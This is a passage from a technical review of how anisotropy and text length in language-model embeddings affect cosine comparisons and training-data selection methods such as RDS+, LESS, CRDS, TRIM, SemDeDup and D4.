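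Sampling is a simpler explanation. If all 768 coordinates contribute about equally, the cosine of two unrelated texts computed from a random half of them differs from the full cosine by only about 0.036. Many rankings would change little with an error of that size. Embeddings can therefore rank texts well without using every dimension, so unused dimensions are weak evidence of harm.

### Dispersion and prediction

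*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Livescu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the claim that anisotropic models perform worse. The paper defines dispersion as the average cosine distance between a model's vectors for different texts. The researchers grouped 100,000 segments of 512 tokens by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models, the final-layer vectors of easily predicted segments were more dispersed. All segments had the same length, so length collapse can't explain the pattern.

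This comparison is between easy and hard texts within one model. It doesn't show that a model with more dispersed vectors predicts better, since hard texts might resemble one another.

To compare models, Li, Livescu and colleagues added two average distances in the output embedding table, one among digits and one between digits and everyday words. They report that this sum perfectly ranks a set of Qwen models by their scores on a mathematics benchmark. Their figures support this only among models of the same size. By cosine distance, a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 93.9 percent has a sum of 1.31, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 35.0 percent has a sum of 1.36. Across the eight models with published figures, the rank correlation between sum and score is only about 0.1 with cosine distances and 0.4 with Euclidean distances.

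The strongest evidence is an experiment that changed dispersion directly. Li, Livescu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, with and without a loss term that pushed vectors apart. When the training data mixed Wikipedia text with Python code, the term pushed apart only vectors from different sources. The table gives test perplexity after 1,000 steps (lower is better).

| Learning rate | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia, mixed training | Code, mixed training |
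|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 → 108.2 | 171.7 → 158.8 | 23.8 → 22.3 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 → 93.6 | 175.7 → 150.2 | 22.8 → 20.8 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 → 82.0 | 166.9 → 155.2 | 22.1 → 20.5 |

The extra term helped in every case, but these models were trained on only about 33 million tokens, and the gain might disappear with longer training. In the Wikipedia-only runs, halving the learning rate helped far more than adding the term. Li, Livescu and colleagues tried eleven strengths for the term at each learning rate and chose the best, and they caution that their results don't establish causation.

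*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* gives reasons to doubt a general link between geometry and performance. It covers 108 models with 4 million to 75 million parameters, trained with systematically varied settings. A higher effective rank of the output table usually went with a lower loss, but models with nearly the same loss could differ in effective rank by a factor of two. Small Pythia models get worse late in training as their effective rank collapses, and earlier work had treated the collapse as the cause. In the new experiments, a model of the same size had an even lower effective rank without getting worse. Average cosine and the geometry of the final layer didn't reliably predict performance either. A likely reason is that settings such as batch size affect both geometry and performance.

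Training that improves a model's predictions also doesn't necessarily make its embeddings better for finding similar texts. Li, Livescu and colleagues trained a Llama model further and tracked groups of passages that continued with the same ten words. As the model's loss fell, the vectors moved apart even within these groups, which may help the model distinguish contexts.

### Restoring isotropy during training

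*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus et al., 2021) tested whether making BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT more isotropic improves them, as it should if anisotropy is harmful. The three methods were a penalty on high cosines, spectrum control (a penalty that evens out the variance of the output table) and normalising flows. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, only two of 100 comparisons with the unmodified models showed a significant improvement, about as many as chance would produce.

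They also tested translation with a multilingual model, M-BART. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations, and an isotropy score of 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Isotropy score | English–Romanian BLEU | German–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88–0.89 | 26.2 | 22.8 |
| Cosine penalty | 0.88–0.89 | 26.1 | 23.0 |
| Spectrum control | 1.00 | 22.9 | 16.3 |

Spectrum control made the output table almost perfectly isotropic and made the translations much worse. The other two methods hardly changed the isotropy score, so their lack of effect is weak evidence about whether isotropy helps. The damage from spectrum control may also come from how it constrains the weights. On some GLUE tasks, models trained with it predicted the same class for every input, which suggests that training had failed.

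Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, both raised and lowered isotropy. Their method, I-STAR, adds $\lambda(1-\text{IsoScore}^\star)$ to the training loss, where IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore that is stable on small batches. Training with a positive $\lambda$ increases isotropy, and a negative $\lambda$ decreases it. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks with five random seeds each. Performance tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly on question answering, textual entailment and sentence similarity.

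With a negative $\lambda$, the models beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task, but by an average of only about 0.35 points. I-STAR also had more settings to tune than the baseline, which could account for part of such a small gain. The results support the claim that fine-tuned models don't need isotropy more strongly than the claim that anisotropy helps them.

Rudman and Eickhoff also tried a penalty on high cosines. It moved the mean towards zero, but IsoScore* stayed at or below 0.007 in the models they checked, so the penalty corrected the offset but not the spread. Task scores fell by about 0.7 points on average, and ALBERT accounted for more than half of the total drop on just two tasks. Correcting either kind of anisotropy therefore gave these models no general benefit.

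### Isotropy and clusters

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, offer a reason why isotropy could hurt. They measure clusters with the silhouette score. For a text whose average distance is $a$ to other texts with its label and $b$ to texts with the nearest other label, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

It approaches 1 when texts with the same label lie close together and far from the rest.

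IsoScore depends on the angle between the list of variances, $V$, and a list of ones. The cosine of that angle is

$$\frac{\sum_i V_i}{\sqrt d\,\|V\|}.$$

The sum in the numerator is proportional to the total squared distance between all pairs of texts, so it grows when any pair moves apart. A high silhouette score requires pairs with the same label to move closer together. Mickus and colleagues conclude that no set of embeddings can both be isotropic and have well-defined clusters.

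The proof leaves out the denominator of the silhouette score, as they acknowledge. This matters because doubling all distances quadruples both the numerator and the denominator, so the score doesn't change. The general claim is also false. If three equally large clusters lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with every text exactly at its cluster's corner, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane. IsoScore is then 1, and so is the silhouette score.

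A weaker version of the claim holds, and it covers most practical cases. If $K$ clusters each shrink to a point, the embeddings vary along at most $K-1$ directions. Their participation ratio is then at most $K-1$, and

$$\text{IsoScore}\le\frac{K-2}{d-1}.$$

For ten labels in 768 dimensions, this is about 0.01. The triangle escapes the limit only because it has more clusters than dimensions.

Training a classifier pushes embeddings towards this arrangement. A linear classifier scores a text $x$ for a label by its dot product with the label's vector $c$, which equals

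$$x\cdot c=\tfrac12\left(\|x\|^2+\|c\|^2-\|x-c\|^2\right).$$

For fixed norms, the score rises as a text's embedding gets closer to its label's vector. Mickus and colleagues checked this on four tasks by adjusting the embeddings directly, without changing the encoder. Over 1,000 updates, silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell, and the correlations between the two ranged from −0.81 to −0.98. They used no held-out data, so the experiment shows how training moves embeddings but doesn't test whether the result works better on new texts.

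Ait-Saada and Nadif's *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (2023) found that highly anisotropic embeddings can give high-quality clusters. The embeddings of a varied pool of training data should be somewhat stretched along some directions, because the topics form clusters. Whitening would weaken that structure, but centring wouldn't.

Mickus and colleagues expect clusters to be less useful for graded similarity judgements, where they can cause sudden jumps in cosine similarity. Clusters can even be harmful. For example, XLM-R placed different languages in separate regions, which made translations harder to find.

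### Dominant directions and cosine

The clearest evidence of harm comes from cosine comparisons without further training. Parupudi found a dominant coordinate in nine encoders. For those nine, the rank correlation between cosine and human labels of sentence pairs averaged 0.324, compared with 0.602 for the other ten. The best alternative measure had a correlation 0.055 higher than cosine's on the nine.

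If the dominant directions cause the problem, removing them should improve cosine and eliminate most of the alternatives' advantage over it. Parupudi removed the leading principal components and rescored every pair. In the nine anisotropic encoders, removing one component raised cosine's correlation to 0.364, and removing ten raised it to 0.417. The best alternative's advantage shrank by 38 percent with one component removed and by 87 percent with ten removed. In the other ten encoders, removing ten components lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, probably because those components held useful information.

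As a control, Parupudi removed ten random directions, which reduced the alternatives' advantage by only 10 percent. The improvement therefore comes from removing the dominant directions rather than from having fewer dimensions. A dominant direction may contain most of the offset, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of the offset from that of uneven variance.

Uneven variance seems to be a better warning sign than the average cosine of random pairs. The share of variance in the largest coordinate correlated at 0.95 with the alternatives' advantage, compared with 0.69 for the average cosine. GPT-2 is an extreme case, with 41 percent of its variance in one coordinate, but the correlation for variance share is still 0.91 without it.

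Removing ten components closed only about a third of the gap between the two groups. Geometry can explain part of the weakness of raw language-model embeddings. But the encoders without a dominant coordinate, most of which had similarity training, probably also learned more about which sentences mean the same thing.

A retrieval result from Takeshita and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They deleted outlier coordinates, those with unusually large average values. For five of their six encoders, this made no more difference than deleting the same number of other coordinates. The exception was E5-Mistral, which is also one of Parupudi's nine anisotropic encoders. Its retrieval score was 0.651 with its 32 outliers deleted and 0.626 with 32 other coordinates deleted.

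### What a classifier can ignore and cosine cannot

The results from fine-tuned models and from cosine comparisons are compatible because a trained model can adapt to the geometry. Let $x=\mu+\tilde x$, where $\mu$ is the corpus mean and $\tilde x$ the residual. A linear classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$ computes

$$w\cdot x+b=w\cdot\tilde x+(b+w\cdot\mu).$$

The offset adds the same number to every text's score, and training can cancel it by choosing a different $b$. If embeddings vary widely along a direction that doesn't help with the task, training can also give that direction a small weight. Cosine similarity has no weights or bias to adjust, so neither correction is possible.

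Suppose the second coordinate of an embedding is 1 for medical texts and −1 for legal ones, while the first varies between −50 and 50 with formatting. A classifier with weights $(0,1)$ separates the topics perfectly, but the large, irrelevant variation in the first coordinate can reverse a ranking by cosine similarity. A medical target at $(50,1)$ has a similarity of 0.9992 with a legal text at $(50,-1)$ and −0.9992 with a medical text at $(-50,1)$. A constant offset would do little harm here. If the first coordinate were 50 for every text, all cosines would be at least 0.999, but medical texts would still be closest to the target.

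The same contrast appears on STS-B, a real sentence-similarity benchmark. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned models to predict its ratings and found that lower isotropy tended to go with better scores. Parupudi instead compared finished embeddings, and on the anisotropic encoders cosine similarity scored 0.087 below the best alternative, the largest gap on any of the seven datasets.

Training a classifier doesn't always compensate for poor embedding geometry. In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on fixed vectors from BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. Standardising each coordinate substantially improved the results, particularly for middle and higher layers. A classifier could in principle learn the same rescaling, but it may not when some coordinates are far larger than others. Wagh and Singh similarly found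 that training a classifier on Mamba vectors became unstable unless they normalised each vector first.

Sajjad and colleagues also compared the vectors directly, using cosine similarity on seven word-similarity datasets. Standardising the vectors and removing their leading components generally helped, and worked best together. Rescaling every coordinate to between 0 and 1 made the results worse, perhaps because it makes all coordinates positive and so creates a new offset.

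Most data selection is closer to the cosine comparisons than to fine-tuning. Targeted selection, near-duplicate removal and diversity selection usually compare finished embeddings, with no training step in which a model could learn to ignore an offset or a dominant direction. Ding and colleagues found no benefit, but that therefore doesn't show that geometry is harmless in data selection. Parupudi's results are more relevant, although they come from short texts and rated pairs rather than searches through a large pool. They suggest that the risk is greatest with raw hidden states from a language model and usually small with similarity-trained encoders, with exceptions such as E5-Mistral.

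## Selecting examples that resemble a target task

Most research on targeted selection concerns instruction tuning, in which a language model trains on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every pair in the pool and for every target example.
2. Compute the cosine between each target and each pool example.
3. Combine each pool example's similarities to the different targets.
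4. Take the highest-ranked examples until the selection is full, and train on them.

Anisotropy and length can distort step 2 by changing which examples are closest to a given target. They can also distort step 3 by making similarities to one target higher than similarities to another for reasons unrelated to content.

### RDS+

Representation-based data similarity (RDS) embeds texts with a language model's hidden states. Ivison and colleagues' version, RDS+, uses Llama 2 7B, the model they plan to train. They run it on each instruction and response together, up to 2,048 tokens, and take the position-weighted average of the last-layer vectors.

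If the response takes up the second half of a text, position weighting gives its tokens 75 percent of the weight. The weighting hardly reduces the effect of length, because in the averaging model from earlier, a position-weighted average over $L$ tokens cancels as much noise as a plain average over $\tfrac34L$ tokens.

The pool has 5.8 million examples, of which 4.1 million come from a single dataset, Open Orca. For each of seven tasks, Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples, trained a model on them and tested it on that task. They picked examples for each of the task's targets in turn. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has 8 targets, so each gets 1,250 examples. SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, has 500 targets, so each gets 20. A single hub can have little effect on the selection, because it leaves the pool once it has been picked. But a crowded region of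 generic texts could still supply many of the 1,250 examples for a GSM8K target.

Ivison and colleagues compared RDS+ with random selection and with two similarity-trained encoders, NV-Embed-v2 and GTR-base. They also tested LESS (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which uses gradients instead of embeddings. The table gives average scores over the seven tasks.

| Selection method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million |
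|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across source datasets | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR-base | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too costly to run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+ beat balanced random choice by 4.2 points with the small pool and 9.4 with the large one. Nearly two thirds of the larger gain came from two tasks. The score on GSM8K rose from 16.5 to 33.9, and the score on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges answers to open-ended requests, rose from 29.0 to 53.5. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the gain was only 2.2 points. NV-Embed-v2 led a major embedding benchmark at the time but hardly beat random choice, so scores on such benchmarks are poor predictors of how well an encoder selects training data.

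The choice of text to embed affected the average more than the pooling method, which changed it by at most one point. With the small pool, RDS+ scored 46.4 on the whole text, 45.1 on the response alone and 43.2 on the instruction alone. Ivison and colleagues found the result for responses surprising, because some responses contain little more than the letter of a multiple-choice answer. An embedding of such a response may mostly reflect its format and length, which could still help find examples in the same format.

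An older version of RDS did much worse. Xia and colleagues used only the last token's vector to select 5 percent of a pool of 270,000 examples, and RDS scored below random choice on all three tasks: 45.0 against 46.5 on MMLU, 36.7 against 38.9 on the reasoning benchmark BBH, and 46.8 against 52.7 on TyDi QA, which has questions in nine languages. Last-token pooling is probably not the main cause, since it scored 45.4 in Ivison and colleagues' comparison, well above random choice. The two versions also combine scores differently. Xia and colleagues averaged the targets within each subtask, then ranked each pool example by its highest similarity to any subtask.

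In one of their examples, this RDS matched the language of the target question but not its task. The question was in Bengali, and it chose a Bengali example of hate-speech detection, while LESS chose an English example of answering questions from a passage. Language may be a dominant direction in these hidden states, as it was in XLM-R's sentence embeddings. But a search based on word frequencies also returned Bengali texts from other tasks, so anisotropy isn't needed to explain the result.

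Ivison and colleagues also computed the embeddings with eight different models and trained a model on each resulting selection. The data selected with Llama 2 7B gave an average score of 63.0, while the data selected with Llama 2 13B gave 60.5, the lowest of the eight. Differences in embedding geometry could explain this gap, but they did not test this, and their ablations did not include centring or whitening. Their results therefore show that RDS+ can select useful data with raw hidden states, but not whether correcting those states would improve the selection.

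### Combining scores across targets

To choose one training set for all seven tasks, Ivison and colleagues scored each pool example for each task by its highest similarity to any of that task's targets. They then tried two ways to select 326,000 examples. Taking the highest-scoring remaining example for each task in turn gave an average performance of 50.9, while taking the examples with the highest mean score across the seven tasks gave 47.9. With GTR-base embeddings, the same two methods gave 48.0 and 44.9.

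To explain the gap, they plotted the similarities of the top 10,000 examples for two of the tasks, GSM8K and AlpacaEval. The GSM8K similarities were consistently higher, so they concluded that GSM8K dominated the average and that AlpacaEval got too few useful examples. A similarity of 0.8 indicates a different degree of relevance for a maths problem than for a chat request.

A higher level alone can't cause this problem when scores are averaged, because adding a constant to every GSM8K similarity raises every example's average equally. GSM8K gains influence only if its similarities also vary more across the pool. A plot of each task's top 10,000 doesn't show that variation. Averaging also favours examples that are moderately similar to everything, as in this invented pool of three:

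| Pool example | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Chat exchange | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Generic text | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

When two examples are selected, ranking by either the average or the highest score picks the generic text and the maths problem, while taking turns picks the maths problem and the chat exchange. Lowering every GSM8K similarity by 0.3 would not change the selections made by the average or by taking turns, but ranking by the highest score would then pick the chat exchange and the maths problem.

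In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) later compared several selection rules on the same gradient vectors. The highest-score rule consistently lagged on three of five tasks, and they suspect that it chooses examples close to only some of the targets. Taking turns among the targets tended to work best for small selections. For larger ones, methods that match the selection to all the targets at once, or that give less weight to candidates in dense regions, often did better. With a different candidate pool, no rule was consistently best.

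Ivison and colleagues' multi-task method only partly avoids the problem. It selects examples for each task in turn, but within a task it scores each example by its highest similarity to any of the task's targets. If one target has high similarities to everything, perhaps because it is long or generic, it can determine most of the examples selected for that task. Selecting examples for each target in turn, as in the single-task experiments, prevents this.

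### Whitening and random projection in CRDS

*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* builds on RDS+ by changing the embeddings. Its method, Compressed Representation Data Selection (CRDS), is the most direct test so far of a geometric correction in targeted selection.

A preliminary experiment replaced every coordinate of the pool embeddings with its sign, 1 or −1, and left the target embeddings unchanged. The selected examples were almost the same as before. A model trained on them scored 87.72 percent on GSM8K, compared with 87.64 percent for the original embeddings. The paper concludes that the embeddings are highly redundant.

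The signs keep more information than this conclusion suggests. If a vector's coordinates follow a normal distribution around zero, its cosine with the vector of their signs is about 0.8, and over 4,096 coordinates most of the rounding errors cancel. After the replacement, a coordinate with the same sign in every pool embedding adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it can't affect the ranking. Since the replacement hardly changed the selection, dominant dimensions with a constant sign probably had little influence before it. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because four encoders all scored between 87.4 and 87.7 percent in the same setting.

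The main experiments trained Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 70,000 or 100,000 examples selected from a pool of 2 million. One version, CRDS-W, whitens Llama 2 7B's embeddings using a mean and covariance from 500,000 pool examples and keeps 512 or 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions. The other, CRDS-R, takes the last 18 layers of Qwen3-8B, compresses each with a random matrix and joins the results. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, with five training runs each. The last two rows average the paper's separate results for each number of dimensions.

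| Training data | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| CRDS-R | 83.26 | 83.31 |
| CRDS-W, as reported | 83.96 | 83.86 |
| CRDS-W, always 512 dimensions | 83.27 | 82.00 |
| CRDS-W, always 1,024 dimensions | 82.97 | 83.16 |

The reported scores for CRDS-W use whichever number of dimensions did better on each benchmark, chosen after seeing the results. By those scores, CRDS-W with 70,000 examples, 3.5 percent of the dataset, seems to beat RDS+ by 1.36 points and also to beat training on all 2 million examples, which scored 83.25. With 512 dimensions on every benchmark, its advantage over RDS+ falls to 0.67 points for 70,000 examples, and for 100,000 examples it does worse than random selection. Most of that drop comes from BBH, where 512 dimensions scored 72.63 and 1,024 scored 80.10.

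The gain also can't be attributed to removing anisotropy alone, because CRDS-W subtracts the mean, equalises the variances and discards at least three quarters of the dimensions. In the paper's tests of sizes from 128 to 4,096, performance was best at 768, so discarding dimensions seems to matter. Comparing centring alone, dimension reduction without rescaling, and whitening in all dimensions would separate the three effects.

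Better selection evidently doesn't require more isotropic embeddings. CRDS-R uses a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products and so leaves both the offset and the elongation largely in place. With 70,000 examples, it still improved on RDS+ by 0.66 points, about the same gain as whitening with 512 dimensions. CRDS-R also uses a different encoder and many more layers, either of which could explain its gain.

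The advantage of RDS+ over random choice nearly vanished in these experiments. Ling's pool is a balanced, curated dataset, whereas Ivison and colleagues deliberately built an unbalanced pool of mixed quality. A random sample from a curated pool is already good, so any selection method has less room to improve on it.

### Gradient similarity and short responses

LESS estimates gradient-based influence from an approximation for one step of gradient descent. If a model trains on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, its loss on a target $z'$ changes by about

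$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z')\cdot\nabla\ell(z),$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. A large positive dot product means that training on $z$ should improve the model's predictions on $z'$.

Xia and colleagues found that this rule strongly favours short responses. An example's gradient is the average of its response tokens' gradients, and this average tends to be smaller for longer responses because parts of the token gradients cancel. They report that the preference for short examples markedly reduced performance, so they replaced the dot product with cosine similarity.

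The averaging model explains why short responses get the highest scores. If token gradients consist of a shared mean and independent noise, length doesn't change the expected dot product with a target, but the standard deviation falls as $1/\sqrt L$. It is therefore ten times as large for 10-token responses as for 1,000-token ones, and selecting the top 5 percent of scores picks mostly short responses. With cosine similarity between embeddings, averaging tends to favour long texts instead.

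Cosine removes the direct effect of a gradient's size, but length may still matter. LESS adapts the formula to the optimiser Adam, which combines each new gradient with momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. With the usual settings, and before Adam rescales each parameter, a candidate's vector is

$$0.9\,m+0.1\,\nabla\ell(z),$$

where $m$ is the momentum. Since $m$ is the same for every candidate, it acts as an offset. A long response has a smaller gradient, so its vector lies closer to this common direction and its cosine with a target depends less on its content. The highest scores could then still go mainly to short responses, unless the target's gradient points along $m$. How much this matters depends on the size of $m$ relative to a single example's gradient.

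Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* (2024) explains the switch to cosine in similar terms. It argues that the formula is sound and that the length problem shows selection should ideally work on individual tokens, though calculating a gradient for every token would take too much compute.

### TRIM's token-level comparison

*TRIM* (Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares individual tokens using hidden states, which take much less compute than gradients. For each distinct token in the target examples, TRIM averages the token's normalised hidden states into a "fingerprint", giving more weight to occurrences that are important according to the model's attention. It then compares each token of a candidate with the fingerprint for the same token. If the token has no fingerprint, TRIM uses the one for the most similar token and lowers the score.

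With 5 percent of the examples selected, TRIM averaged 48.56 on MMLU, BBH and TyDi QA, compared with 48.27 for LESS and 45.14 for random choice. TRIM's lead was much larger when the researchers selected examples for GSM8K from a general pool. TRIM scored 29.52, LESS 20.72 and random choice 18.21, while training on the whole pool gave 30.25.

For GSM8K, the examples that TRIM selected averaged 446 tokens, compared with 323 for LESS and 259 for TAGCOS, another gradient-based method. Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that TRIM reduces a bias towards short texts. The three averages alone don't establish this, because we would also need the average length in the pool to tell whether LESS selects unusually short texts or TRIM selects unusually long ones.

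TRIM's scoring rule favours long texts. Half of a candidate's score comes from the average similarity of its tokens and half from the highest, apart from a small extra term. The highest of many values tends to exceed the highest of a few, so a long text tends to score higher even if its tokens are no more relevant. If token similarities are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest is typically 0.25 above the average in a text of 100 tokens and 0.32 above it in a text of 1,000. TRIM may have replaced a preference for short texts with one for long texts, though its results on GSM8K suggest that the selected texts were useful.

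### Are longer choices an artifact or a benefit?

Nayak and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on length in embedding-based selection. They used RDS+, GTR embeddings and LESS to select 10,000 examples for each of five tasks from a pool of about 198,000. All three methods used cosine similarity and selected examples for each target in turn, so only the vectors differed. For every task, RDS+ and GTR selected longer texts on average than LESS.

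The difference is in the direction that length collapse predicts, but that doesn't prove length collapse caused it. Nayak and colleagues compared the three selections with one another and with the targets, not with a random sample from the pool, so, as with TRIM, the difference could arise because LESS selects short texts. The longer texts might also be better matches. A worked solution to a maths problem is long because it contains many steps, so a search for similar texts should return other long solutions.

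Nayak and colleagues suggest that longer texts may explain why RDS+ and GTR become more competitive as selections grow. Longer examples could help by showing more reasoning or more complete answers. They also contain more tokens, so a model gets more training from 10,000 long examples than from 10,000 short ones. A gain from the extra tokens would not show that the selection was more relevant to the task.

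*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* tested a baseline that chose examples purely by length, taking those with the longest responses. This had opposite effects in two experiments. The figures are averages over the same four benchmarks.

| Model and selection | Random | Longest responses | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-2.0, 70,000 of 2 million | 82.58 | 74.24 | 82.60 |
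| Qwen2.5-7B, 40,000 of 939,344 | 67.64 | 73.62 | 67.65 |

Selecting the longest responses lowered Ling's average by more than 8 points and raised Qwen's by 6, so longer examples aren't always better. The experiments used different models and pools, and the table doesn't show which was responsible for the difference. The Qwen result also counts against the idea that RDS+ works mainly by selecting long texts, because RDS+ did no better than random choice there even though selecting the longest responses helped. Either RDS+ didn't select much longer texts in that experiment, or moderately longer texts don't bring the same benefit as the longest ones.

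Other results suggest that RDS+ helps partly for reasons other than resemblance to the task. Ivison and colleagues repeated their multi-task selection with targets from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, instead of examples from the seven tasks. The average was 50.4, almost as high as the 50.9 with the tasks' own examples. The Arena Hard targets may have led RDS+ to select generally good examples, perhaps including longer ones. But with a newer pool and model, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, Arena Hard targets gave 67.3, below both the tasks' own examples (76.1) and balanced random selection (74.7).

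Nayak and colleagues tested whether closer examples are more useful. They ranked the pool by closeness to the targets, divided it into ten groups, and trained a model on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the loss on the targets rose steadily with distance. With RDS+ and GTR, the relation was weak and inconsistent, and for RDS+ on BBH the most distant group gave the lowest loss. But a lower loss did not always mean better test scores. In the closest group, GTR's examples gave better scores than LESS's on four of the five tasks, despite a higher loss.

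Length could be one reason for the weak relation. If an embedding ranks texts partly by length, the groups closest to and farthest from the target differ in length as well as in relevance, and the two differences can affect the loss in opposite directions. Noise and irrelevant dominant directions could also weaken the relation. Nayak and colleagues did not match the groups for length, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

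## Removing duplicates and selecting for diversity

Duplicate removal and diversity selection, unlike targeted selection, compare the texts in a pool only with one another. If an encoder places the embeddings of long texts close together, both methods will treat those texts as redundant, however much their content differs.

### How SemDeDup works

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, set out a procedure with five steps:

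1. Compute an embedding for every item, using CLIP (an encoder trained on captioned images) for images or OPT (a GPT-style language model) for text.
2. Group the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres.
3. Compute the cosine of every pair within each cluster.
4. Treat a pair as duplicates if its cosine is at least $1-\varepsilon$.
5. From each group of duplicates, keep the item least similar to the cluster centre and delete the rest.

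Clustering makes the procedure computationally feasible. With $k$ clusters of equal size, it reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of $k$, and $k$ was 50,000 for their images and 11,000 for their texts. But duplicates in different clusters are never compared. NVIDIA lists essentially the same steps in the documentation for NeMo Curator, its data preparation tool.

Abbas and colleagues removed 37 percent of a collection of 440 million captioned images without lowering a CLIP model's accuracy at recognising objects. Removing half lowered it by less than 0.5 percent. One cluster in the collection held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. They also report efficiency gains of 15 percent for language models trained on C4, a corpus of web text.

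The image results provide no evidence about the effect of length, because CLIP divides every image into the same number of patches. Texts vary in length, and the threshold in step 4 does not adjust for this.

### One threshold for texts of all lengths

The averaging model from earlier, with $r=20$ and no topics, illustrates the problem in an idealised form. In the table, a near-copy is a text with a tenth of its tokens replaced by unrelated ones.

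| Tokens in each text | Cosine of two unrelated texts | Cosine of a text and its near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

A threshold of 0.95 would keep two unrelated 100-token texts, but it would treat any two unrelated texts with more than 380 tokens each as duplicates, including two 1,000-token texts. It would also miss the near-copy of a 10-token text. No single threshold works for all three lengths, because the 10-token text and its near-copy have a lower similarity score than the two unrelated 1,000-token texts.

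Subtracting the true mean would solve the problem in this model. Unrelated pairs would have an expected cosine of 0 and near-copies would have a cosine of 0.9, whatever their length. The threshold would also have to be lower, since every near-copy in the table would fall below 0.95.

The error is less extreme for real texts, because they have topics. With the topic term from earlier ($q=0.4$), two unrelated 1,000-token texts have a cosine of 0.70, so deduplication would keep both. But two different 1,000-token texts on the same topic would have a cosine of 0.99 and count as duplicates, while two 100-token texts on the same topic would have a cosine of 0.88 and both be kept. Clustering doesn't prevent this, because texts on the same topic usually fall in the same cluster.

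Thresholds also transfer badly between corpora. In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tuned SemDeDup to remove half of each of two web corpora. This took an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 (a cosine threshold of 0.995) for the heavily filtered DCLM, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 (a threshold of 0.75) for the less filtered FineWeb. The usual threshold of 0.95 would therefore have removed more than half of DCLM and less than half of FineWeb.

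Length could explain part of this difference. FineWeb had almost twice as many documents for the same number of tokens, so DCLM's documents were about twice as long on average. Longer texts should have higher cosines. But in the averaging model, doubling the length of long texts only halves the distance between them, whereas the two values of $\varepsilon$ differ by a factor of 50. Most of the difference probably comes from the content of the corpora or how they were filtered.

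*CuraWeb* replaces the strict cut-off with a weighted vote for pairs with cosines between 0.90 and 1.00, to avoid deleting too many borderline documents. However, it uses the same range for short and long texts.

### Thinning out dense regions

Deduplication still leaves many texts that resemble one another without being copies. Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, add a second stage that thins these out:

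1. Run SemDeDup and keep 75 percent of the documents.
2. Cluster the remaining documents again.
3. Discard the documents closest to their cluster centres until the selection reaches the planned size.

The second clustering matters because duplicates distort the first one. Tirumala and colleagues inspected their clusters and found very dense groups of pages generated from a single template, such as advertisements for Nike shoes. K-means had placed many of its centres on such pages. Models trained without the second clustering were significantly worse.

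They then selected a quarter of a large web corpus and trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on that quarter. The model needed 20 percent fewer updates to predict text as well as a model trained on random documents, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks was 2 percent higher. A smaller model did better with two passes over 20 billion selected tokens than with one pass over 40 billion random ones.

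However, D4 made predictions worse on ordinary web pages. These pages tended to lie near the cluster centres, which step 3 thins out. The result shows that an embedding's position affects what the model learns, but also that central documents are useful for predicting other central documents.

Density-based pruning, a 2024 method by some of the same researchers, decides how many items to keep from each cluster. It was developed for image-text data and works as follows:

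1. Remove duplicates and cluster the remaining items.
2. For each cluster, compute the average distance from its members to its centre, and from its centre to the nearest other centres.
3. Multiply the two distances, and allot more places to clusters with a larger product.
4. Fill each cluster's places with the members farthest from its centre.

Both methods treat a tight cluster as having little variety. With averaged token vectors, a cluster could also be tight because its texts are long, and density-based pruning would keep fewer texts from it than from an equally varied cluster of short ones. In a cluster of mixed lengths, both methods would tend to discard the long texts first, because they lie closer to the centre. These effects are inferred from the model. D4 uses the last token's vector instead of an average, and Tirumala and colleagues did not report the lengths of the documents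 it kept.

### Farthest-point selection

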